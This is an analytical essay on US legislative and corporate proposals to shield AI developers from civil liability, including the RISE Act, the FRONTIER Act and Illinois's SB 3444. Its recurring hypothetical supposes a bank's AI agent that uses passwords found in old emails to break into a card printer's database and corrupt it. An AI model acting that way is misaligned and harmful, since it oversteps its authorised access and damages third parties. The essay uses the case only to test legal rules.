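Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act* in June 2025. It would make a developer "immune from civil liability for errors" that its AI product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The term covers people who hold a license, owe their clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers.

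Suppose a radiologist uses an AI model to read a scan, the model misses a tumor, and the patient's cancer spreads. Today the patient could sue both the radiologist and the developer. Under the bill, a developer that met the conditions would be dismissed from the case, and the radiologist would be liable only if careless. If the radiologist reasonably trusted a tool with a good record, the patient might receive no compensation, even if the developer had tested the tool poorly.

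The bill protects developers from claims by other people as well as by clients. If an engineer uses AI to design a balcony and the balcony falls on a passer-by, the passer-by could not sue the developer. A patient who consults a chatbot at home could still sue, because no professional was involved. The card printer whose database the bank's AI agent corrupted could also sue, unless a licensed accountant was running the agent for a client.

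To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. The first, a model card, describes the training data, testing, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The second, a model specification, contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the system prompt (text the developer gives the model before the user types anything), any guiding "constitution" and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must explain each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

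These conditions mostly concern disclosure. A developer has to describe its product and the product's weaknesses honestly, but doesn't have to show that the product is reasonably safe. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which is a weak standard if the whole industry discloses little. The specification requirement is more demanding, because developers would have to disclose instructions that users normally never see.

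A developer also has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If the radiology company learned on March 1 that its model misses tumors near metal implants, it would have until March 31 to disclose this. A patient harmed in April because the radiologist did not know could sue the company for negligence, but a patient harmed on March 20 could sue only if the company had acted recklessly.

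The bill's immunity never covers recklessness or willful misconduct. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The bill also preserves state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use, but it removes ordinary negligence and product liability suits. Its definition of "error" includes output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", which is the kind of harm companies have a duty to guard against under negligence law.

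The bill might save developers less in legal fees than they would like. It grants immunity from liability but does not mention immunity from suit, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Section 230, a developer that lost an early motion probably could not appeal until after the trial.

Lummis's office said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill does not create "blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals remain responsible for the advice they give. That is a fair description of the text, since the immunity is conditional and a careless doctor can still be liable. But the argument is strongest when the professional can check the AI's answer, as a lawyer can look up a citation. A radiologist who uses a model because it detects patterns that people miss cannot check it in the same way.

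The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists it there. The bill's effective date, December 1, 2025, has already passed, so if Congress enacted the text unchanged, it would protect developers for acts since that date. The later federal proposals that grant outright immunity would give it to AI companies' auditors and protect the developers by preempting state law.

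### The moratorium that the Senate removed

The broadest attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the moratorium would have restricted states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and technology, the moratorium would have covered state rules on liability, design, performance and documentation.

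The moratorium's effect on lawsuits was open to dispute. The House version exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so the card printer could have argued that its negligence claim survived because negligence law applies to everybody. The moratorium would have been much more likely to block a state liability rule written specifically for AI, such as a statute that let jurors infer a developer's carelessness from an AI malfunction.

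A critical memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website went further, arguing that content generation and recommendation systems would be exempt from state "laws and lawsuits designed to protect children online". The memo is right about state child-safety statutes that target AI or algorithms, but less convincing about ordinary tort suits, because plaintiffs could have relied on the exception for general laws.

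Negotiators cut the moratorium to five years as a compromise, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from the bill. Supporters also failed to add preemption to that year's defense authorization bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The most developed proposals since then have been narrower.

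### The White House recommendations of March 2026

In December 2025 President Trump ordered two advisers to draft recommendations for a uniform national policy on AI. The White House released the resulting National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on March 20, 2026. According to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, the White House explicitly asks Congress to legislate in the framework, which it had not done in earlier documents on AI. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the framework as nonbinding and say that it cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability.

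The framework calls on Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from "penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reads that passage as a liability shield.

How much the provision would shield developers depends on what "penalizing" means. It could mean only fines and other government penalties, in which case a private victim could still sue. It could also include damages, since a state court that orders a developer to pay for a hacker's crime arguably penalizes the developer. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reads the provision broadly, as a bar on holding developers liable.

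In the card printer's case, the developer could not easily use the broader reading to blame a third party's unlawful conduct, because the bank never told its agent to break in. If a criminal had used the same model to attack the printer, the printer would argue that the developer failed to build reasonable safeguards against an obvious misuse. Under today's law the printer could try to prove that, but a statute read broadly might end the claim at the start. Lowenstein Sandler adds that developers may still be liable when the model did not function as designed, and it advises companies to keep logs and authorization records that could prove a third party caused the harm.

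Tran's main concern is state statutes. The framework would let states enforce existing laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but state safety rules often require companies to design products that users cannot misuse. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis, and Tran expects a specific duty like that to survive. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt safeguards as their behavior changes would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did. Tran thinks legislatures might respond by writing narrower rules that are easier to defend.

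Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird finds that the draft generally matches the framework's priorities but differs on the liability of AI developers and proposes repealing Section 230. Republicans who want a single national standard therefore do not all agree on liability rules.

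### The Great American AI Act draft

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft of June 4, 2026. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join.

The 269-page draft would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, though most of the federal duties would apply only to the most advanced models. It defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the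 Great American AI Act* (2026). Both the preemption and the main federal duties would expire after three years.

The draft has the broadest savings clause of these proposals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the draft expressly preserves laws of general applicability, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says these remedies include product liability claims. The card printer could therefore still sue the developer for negligence or defective design.

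The document from Trahan's office says the draft would override some state statutes that define a developer's duty. It names two California laws: one that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. It also says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which means replacing them with similar federal rules that state attorneys general could also enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

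Other statutes would be harder to classify. A state law requiring developers to test, before release, whether their models misuse passwords would regulate development, so it would almost certainly be preempted. If the state instead prohibited companies from offering an agent that breaks into other people's systems, it could say that it was regulating deployment, but the developer would reply that it can comply only by training the model differently. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that chatbot laws are easier to preserve if they govern how a company offers a chatbot to the public than if they require changes to how it trains or tests the underlying model.

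California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. A 2025 letter on the University of San Diego's website, urging the governor to sign it, describes the law as "operatively a single sentence", which applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The law would probably survive because, although it names developers, it changes what they can argue in court without regulating how they build models.

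The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it. The sponsors had released it for comment and did not introduce it in that form.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House. It turns one part of the June draft into a formal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its toughest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

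The bill targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The card printer's $50 million loss is a twentieth of that dollar threshold. Developers that break the rules on reporting, disclosure and audits could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The bill lets federal and state attorneys general enforce it against developers, but does not expressly let victims sue developers under it.

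Its preemption clause differs from the June draft in three ways. It is narrower, because it covers state rules on only three subjects:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of their work on those risks
- the reporting of safety incidents to governments

It also has no expiry date, and its savings clause no longer mentions common-law remedies. The clause preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, laws on how deployers and users employ AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for state governments' own use of AI.

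The missing words matter because the clause would stop states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" on the three subjects. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word "requirements" in a federal law on medical devices included duties under state tort law. A jury verdict can therefore count as a state requirement. An AI developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that Congress dropped the common-law exception on purpose. But the June draft was never introduced, so judges may give it little weight.

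Most negligence and design-defect suits should still survive. A claim that the developer should have tested its model better or blocked the use of stolen passwords does not concern disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Negligence law is also generally applicable and does not target AI developers.

Claims for failure to warn are weaker. If the card printer sued because the developer had not warned the bank about the model, it would be asking a state court to enforce a duty to disclose. The bill defines disclosure to include giving a state, the public "or other person" information about a model's capabilities that relates to catastrophic risk, and the developer would argue that this covers the warning. The printer would reply that every manufacturer has to warn of known dangers, and that a duty older than AI is not one of the "new substantive obligations" that the clause prohibits.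 The printer has the better argument, but the developer's is good enough to make the case longer and more expensive. The sponsors could settle the question by restoring the June draft's reference to common-law remedies.

The bill also does not explain whether a "new" obligation is one that a state adopts after the bill becomes law or one that adds to the federal rules. Under the first reading, California's existing disclosure requirements would survive, which seems to be the opposite of what the sponsors want.

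A state statute defining a developer's duty would be more likely to survive under the FRONTIER Act than under the June draft, as long as it avoided the three subjects. Suppose a state required developers to take reasonable care to stop their agents from breaking into computers, and let victims sue. The statute would not qualify for the general-laws exception, because it targets AI developers, but it would not need an exception, because it requires care rather than a report or an audit. If the state also required developers to publish the results of their break-in tests, the FRONTIER Act would probably preempt that requirement. AB 316 also looks safe under the Act.

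A developer that passed a federal audit could also argue that a jury verdict finding its precautions careless conflicts with the federal judgment. The auditors have to assess whether those precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a test that weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car without an airbag because it conflicted with a federal regulation that let carmakers choose among safety devices, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving common-law liability. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, on state laws, does not address whether passing an audit affects a lawsuit. Adding a sentence that passing an audit is no defense would weaken the developer's argument considerably.

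Auditors get the strongest shield in any of these texts. A licensed auditor would be "immune from suit and liability" over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The Ninth Circuit found this kind of language in the PREP Act but not in Section 230. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also borrows the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct, and an auditor that followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance cannot have committed it as a matter of law. Someone who lost only property could not sue the auditor, even if it had deliberately hidden a danger, although the government could revoke its license.

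The bill does not state a reason for the auditors' immunity. The likely reason is that an auditing firm would have trouble insuring itself against a disaster that kills hundreds of people. But the immunity also gives auditors less reason to be careful about the disasters the bill is meant to prevent. In states with several liability, victims could also lose the share of damages that matches the fault jurors assign to the auditor.

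Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the June draft, gave the bill a mixed reception in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan showed no further action.

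### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

The Senate's main proposal has no public text. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing it. Under the proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

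Whether a "duty of care" would make it easier for victims to sue depends on who can enforce it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described an approach in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If only the secretary can enforce the duty, it would not directly give victims a right to sue.

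The effect on lawsuits would depend on what "laws" means in the preemption clause. If it means state statutes and regulations, the families of people killed by an AI-designed pathogen could still sue the developer for negligence, and could perhaps use the federal duty as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If it includes tort law, they might have no claim against the developer, because their suit would concern a risk on which states could no longer make law. The reports do not mention a savings clause or a private right of action. When the text appears, those two provisions will be the first things to check for to tell whether the bill contains a liability shield.

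*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely vehicle for action in 2026 but reported disagreements in the talks over how far it should go. Cruz had canceled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, and no text was public by mid-September, according to Stan. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She later released her own framework on catastrophic risks, on the same day that Trahan released her proposal to make it easier to sue developers (*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Law360).

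### Is preemption a shield in effect?

Critics often describe preemption as protection for AI companies even when a bill never mentions liability. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft takes the current floor for state AI legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling". He credits state lawmakers with protecting families when Congress stalled. MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, warned on the group's behalf that the draft threatened state laws protecting artists, children online and civil rights. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control over AI but said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

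Obernolte and Trahan answer that people in every state face the same risks from AI and should get the same protection. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that someone will govern AI in any case, so Congress has to decide whether to build a clear national framework. DLA Piper quotes them as saying that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Trahan's office says the draft would preserve ordinary lawsuits, let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules and end the preemption after three years, which would force Congress to revisit the subject.

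The sponsors are right that the June draft would preserve ordinary lawsuits. Its savings clause names common-law remedies, and a court would have to ignore that plain wording to throw out the card printer's negligence suit. MacKenzie's warning about children seems too broad, because DLA Piper concludes that laws on companion chatbots would remain in force. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's caution about laws that reach into model training applies to some of them.

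The critics have a stronger argument about the gaps in the common law, which the savings clause would preserve. If the bank's agent had only tricked the card printer into paying a false invoice, the printer could still sue but would probably lose. A state could fix this by passing a statute that gives developers a duty of care for purely financial losses. Under the June draft, it could not do so by telling developers how to train or test their models, at least for three years.

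State statutes also help plaintiffs prove ordinary negligence, because many states let them use the violation of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness. If Congress displaced those statutes, plaintiffs would have to rely on the federal rules. Both House texts focus on catastrophes, so they would offer little guidance in a case about a single corrupted database.

The word "shield" overstates the effect of the House proposals. States could still write liability rules for the release and use of AI, and a rule that made developers pay when their agents defraud strangers would have a good chance of surviving because it regulates deployment. The word fits the 2025 moratorium better, because that would have covered state rules on AI at every stage and lasted ten years. It is too early to say whether the word fits the Senate draft, which has no text yet. The table assumes that Congress enacts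 each proposal in its latest known form.

| Proposal | What it would block | What would survive | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Suits over AI errors in licensed professionals' work, if the developer published its documents | Claims for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud; claims by consumers who used AI directly | In Senate committee |
| 2025 moratorium | State laws regulating AI, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like other technology | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
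| White House recommendations | State rules on AI development; state penalties for third parties' misuse, possibly including damages | State laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety | Nonbinding |
| Great American AI Act | State laws on model development, for three years | Negligence and product liability suits; laws on deployment and use | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | State rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date; nearly all suits against licensed auditors over catastrophes | Most negligence and design claims; probably failure-to-warn claims; laws protecting minors | In House committees |
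| Senate duty-of-care draft | State laws on certain catastrophic risks | Unknown | No public text by mid-September |

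## The case for protecting AI companies from lawsuits

AI companies have rarely asked for outright immunity. They more often ask for relief from state rules or protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. The largest developers have publicly disagreed about how much liability they should bear.

### What each company has asked for

OpenAI made the most explicit request for protection. On March 13, 2025, Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, sent proposals for a national AI plan to the White House. He proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing their models and understanding the risks would in return get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that Lehane suggested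 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, as the companies' main contact.

The word "including" suggests that OpenAI wanted other protections too, but Lehane named none. His only example of a state measure was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI harm that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The request therefore covered similar laws, but it is unclear whether it also covered ordinary negligence suits. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

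An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, forced the companies to be more specific. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to Quartz (2026), a critical harm is death or serious injury to 100 or more people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or a bad actor's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

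Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test that would have shown its model gives working instructions for nerve gas, and a terrorist uses them to kill 200 people. Under SB 3444, the families could not recover damages from the developer. The card printer with the $50 million loss could still sue, because its loss is far below the threshold. The threshold also has an odd effect in accidents that involve no weapon, since a careless developer would owe damages if its model seriously injured 99 people but not if it injured 100.

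A developer could also meet the bill's conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The federal option resembles the exchange Lehane had proposed a year earlier.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

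OpenAI then backed away. In written testimony in May, quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward harmonized safety rules, and that some people took its silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement. That explanation is a little hard to accept, because the official synopsis describes the safety documents as conditions of the safe harbor, so not much of the bill would remain without it. The testimony also concerned only Illinois, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still wants the federal protections it sought in 2025.

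OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to follow a safety framework and submit to outside audits. The legislature passed it with bipartisan support, and Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reported that Governor JB Pritzker planned to sign it. The last entry in the legislature's record of SB 3444 is a March extension of its committee deadline.

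In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent to the government on the same day as OpenAI's proposals, Google supports preemption of state laws on the most advanced models and asks that developers not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It does not ask for protection from claims about a developer's own mistakes. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was pushing for loopholes in state chatbot safety laws.

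The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has the most detailed list of proposals. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes a presumption that users, not developers, are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. It also suggests caps on damages, a deadline for suits that runs from a product's release, and several liability, which limits what each defendant owes to its own share of the fault. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says that "AI should not serve as a liability shield", but the sentence refers to people who break the law with AI and then blame the technology. The two documents are somewhat in tension, because the roadmap lets states keep the power to decide tort claims, while the guide has Congress take the lead on liability for AI development.

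Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have publicly asked for protection from damages over AI harm. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta's 2025 request to the White House was for President Trump to declare that training on copyrighted material is fair use.

### The antitrust waiver that Anthropic sought

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a different kind of legal protection on September 12, 2026. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so the labs could be sued for doing this. Amodei therefore wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells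 Lawmakers*.

The waiver would protect the labs from claims that they had colluded, but not from claims that their models had hurt someone. If two labs used it to agree on how their agents should treat passwords, and one of those agents then broke into the card printer's system, the printer could still sue. It might have a better case, because jurors could compare the developer's precautions with the standard the labs had agreed on.

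Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, said three days after the essay that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the labs' calls for a waiver. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Congress the same day about liability exemptions for AI labs. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, accused the companies of using fears of doomsday to justify a cartel. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the labs' lead and keep their prices high. Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, but Lehane said that OpenAI did not currently think a waiver was necessary and had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The a16z roadmap proposes a smaller exception that would let AI companies share information about criminals who use their models for hacking.

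### Developers cannot control every use

Google argues that developers should be protected from damages because they often have "little to no visibility or control" over how a customer uses their models. The a16z guide makes a stronger version of the argument, starting from the principle, which usually favors plaintiffs, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. It concedes that developers can redesign a model and users cannot. But suppose a chatbot refuses to produce illegal content until a user repeatedly manipulates it into doing so. To make that nearly impossible, the developer might have to make the chatbot refuse whole categories of questions or give everyone vaguer answers, which would make the product worse for millions of honest users.

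Other supporters compare AI with infrastructure. a16z points out that Congress helped the early internet grow without regulating TCP/IP, the protocol that moves data between computers. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional expects AI to become a foundational technology, more like energy than social media. In *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Jenner & Block thinks the White House's recommendation on misuse by third parties could lead to a shield like the one that protects gun manufacturers.

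Platformer responded to Google with a hypothetical in which someone uses a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. As Platformer understood Google's argument, the company would not be responsible because it did not know that this person was going to do it. But negligence law requires only that this kind of harm be foreseeable, not that the company know which customer will cause it. In its submission, Google urges the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones, so it would have difficulty arguing that such harm is unforeseeable.

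Negligence law also does not require developers to reduce risk to nearly zero. A developer whose safeguards fail only after determined manipulation already has a good defense. For design claims, the a16z guide itself recommends the risk-weighing test that many courts already use. The argument therefore counts against strict liability, which would make even careful developers pay, but it adds little to the protection negligence law already gives them.

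The presumption a16z proposes would go much further. Its example of a developer who could still be liable is one who "intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing". If judges read the exception that narrowly, most careless developers would escape liability. The misuse argument also doesn't fit the card printer's case, because nobody misused the agent. The bank asked it to settle an invoice, and, unlike TCP/IP, it found passwords in old emails and used them to break into a database.

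### One model and fifty states

Lehane told the White House that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills in 2025, and warned that this patchwork "risks bogging down innovation". The a16z guide argues that a user's rights and responsibilities should not change significantly when they cross a state line.

The argument for protecting AI companies is stronger for jury verdicts than for statutes, because a company can read a statute in advance. Suppose one jury finds a chatbot maker careless because its model kept talking to a suicidal user. A jury in another state then finds a different company careless because its model ended such a conversation and left the user alone. A developer that offers the same model in every state would risk liability whichever way its model responded.

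Makers of cars and drugs face the same problem and still sell their products nationally. The basic elements of negligence are similar in every state, and many of the differences concern how defendants divide the damages, which has little effect on how a developer should build its model. The two verdicts in the example may not conflict if a careful developer would have connected both users to a human counselor.

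Congress could create uniformity without a shield by giving injured people one federal right to sue, with the same standard in every state. OpenAI itself has suggested a milder solution to overlapping safety rules. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with California's law. That would spare developers duplicate work without affecting anyone's claim for damages.

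The memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website condemned the 2025 moratorium as "the total suspension of all rules and legal consequences" for harm caused by computers. That overstated the moratorium's reach, but it would be fair criticism of a bill that displaced state tort law without replacing it. The patchwork argument is a good reason to have one set of federal rules on testing and reporting, but a poor reason to stop injured people from suing.

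### Start-ups and open models

Litigation costs money even for a defendant that wins. The a16z guide notes that many start-ups have no in-house lawyer, and calls litigation "a tax on their time". If a vague duty of care lets a weak claim survive an early motion to dismiss, the start-up has to hand over documents and sit through depositions, and it may settle a case it would have won. The guide warns that the market could become a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive the lawsuits.

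Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot monitor how people use copies on their own computers or withdraw those copies. Three Stanford University research groups (CRFM, RegLab and HAI) told the government in 2025 that they preferred technical measures, such as better tracking, to "rigid liability frameworks that are impractical for open model developers".

Martin Casado of a16z argued that developer liability would also break with decades of practice. Fortune (2024) reported that he called SB 1047 the worst AI bill then before American lawmakers because it made developers liable. He was roughly right about the history. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how software companies have avoided product liability through contract terms that consumers have little or no power to negotiate. But those terms bind only the customers who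 accepted them. The card printer never agreed to the developer's terms, so they do not justify making the printer bear the loss.

The shields legislators have proposed do not fit this argument well. SB 3444 covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, so it would have protected OpenAI and left a start-up with a cheaper model fully liable. Many AI start-ups also build their products on a larger company's model, which puts them in the bank's position. If a shield protects the larger company, an injured person will sue the start-up instead.

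Congress could cut the cost of weak lawsuits more directly. The a16z guide suggests early dismissal and rules that make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees, like those some states use against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Early dismissal is sensible if the standard is clear. Fee-shifting is riskier because it would also deter a small company with a good claim against a rich developer. A third suggestion, to let only government officials bring cases about AI development, would leave victims without compensation unless officials sought it for them.

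Open-model developers need less special treatment than they fear, at least under negligence law. A jury considers what was reasonable for the particular defendant, so a developer that cannot monitor its model is not careless merely for failing to monitor it. But a developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it carefully before release. The start-up argument justifies cheaper legal procedures and exempting small developers from strict liability, but it does not justify shielding the largest companies.

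### Professionals who choose the tool

The RISE Act, the Lummis bill, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, on the theory that someone who exercises professional judgment should answer for the result. Google makes a similar argument about business customers in general, saying they are often "best placed to understand the risks of downstream uses". A hospital knows its patients, its scanners and how many minutes a radiologist has for each image, while the developer may know none of this. Google proposes that whoever has the most control over each step be responsible for it, and that developers give their customers the documentation they need.

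Google's principle, applied consistently, leaves developers liable for their own mistakes. If a model misses tumors in older women because its training data included few scans of them, the developer made the mistake, and the radiologist probably had no way to notice it. Drug law divides responsibility in a similar way. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states follow, a drugmaker that adequately warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient. But the drugmaker can still be liable if the drug was contaminated or the warning left out a known risk.

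A rule like that would make sense for AI in medicine. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey 2026) argues that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different liability rules, and a16z agrees in its guide that medicine and mental health may need their own. So the argument justifies letting a developer meet its duty to warn by informing the professional, but not immunity for errors the professional could not have caught.

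### The fear of creating evidence

Careful testing leaves records that can help a plaintiff. If a developer's engineers write a memo saying that their agent uses stray passwords in two of every thousand trial runs, the card printer's lawyer will eventually show it to a jury. The a16z guide argues that looking for harmful uses or telling others about a vulnerability should not increase a developer's liability, and it calls for legal protection for companies that promptly report failures to a federal agency.

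This is the most persuasive argument, partly because some people who favor liability share the concern. Ramakrishnan calls it "in certain respects perverse" to rely only on liability after the fact while society depends on developers to discover the risks. But Ramakrishnan's remedy is regulation, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. A company under such supervision could not avoid damaging evidence by failing to look for it.

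The protection a16z wants for reports is modest and modeled on a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That law bars suits based solely on the filing of a report and keeps the report out of evidence, but victims can still sue over the attack and obtain the company's other records. Federal courts treat repairs similarly. If a store fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer cannot use the repair to prove that the store was negligent. Congress could protect AI developers' incident reports in the same way, and the card printer could still recover its $50 million if it proved its case with other evidence. The argument justifies a protection of that size, but not a cap or an immunity.

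### Immunity in exchange for safety measures

OpenAI's 2025 proposal and SB 3444 were both versions of Haykel's carrot. This approach can work before anyone is hurt, whereas a court awards damages only afterward. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns, and the threat of damages beyond that amount doesn't affect its decisions. The public may therefore benefit more from an inspection that finds the danger before release than from a claim against a bankrupt company.

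The value of the exchange depends on what the companies give up, and SB 3444 required very little of them. Gabriel Weil told Munis that publishing a safety plan was "a very weak requirement" in return for nearly total protection from liability for extreme events. Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case, and that the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous.

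Illinois's later bill, SB 315, requires outside audits, which SB 3444 did not, and follows the California and New York laws in imposing duties on developers without a liability safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Their support makes it hard to argue that legislators must offer immunity to get transparency.

Some proposals would rely on insurance to make companies careful. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) reply that insurance probably won't work without liability. A developer that nobody can sue has little reason to buy a policy, and an insurer that will never pay a claim has no reason to charge a reckless developer more.

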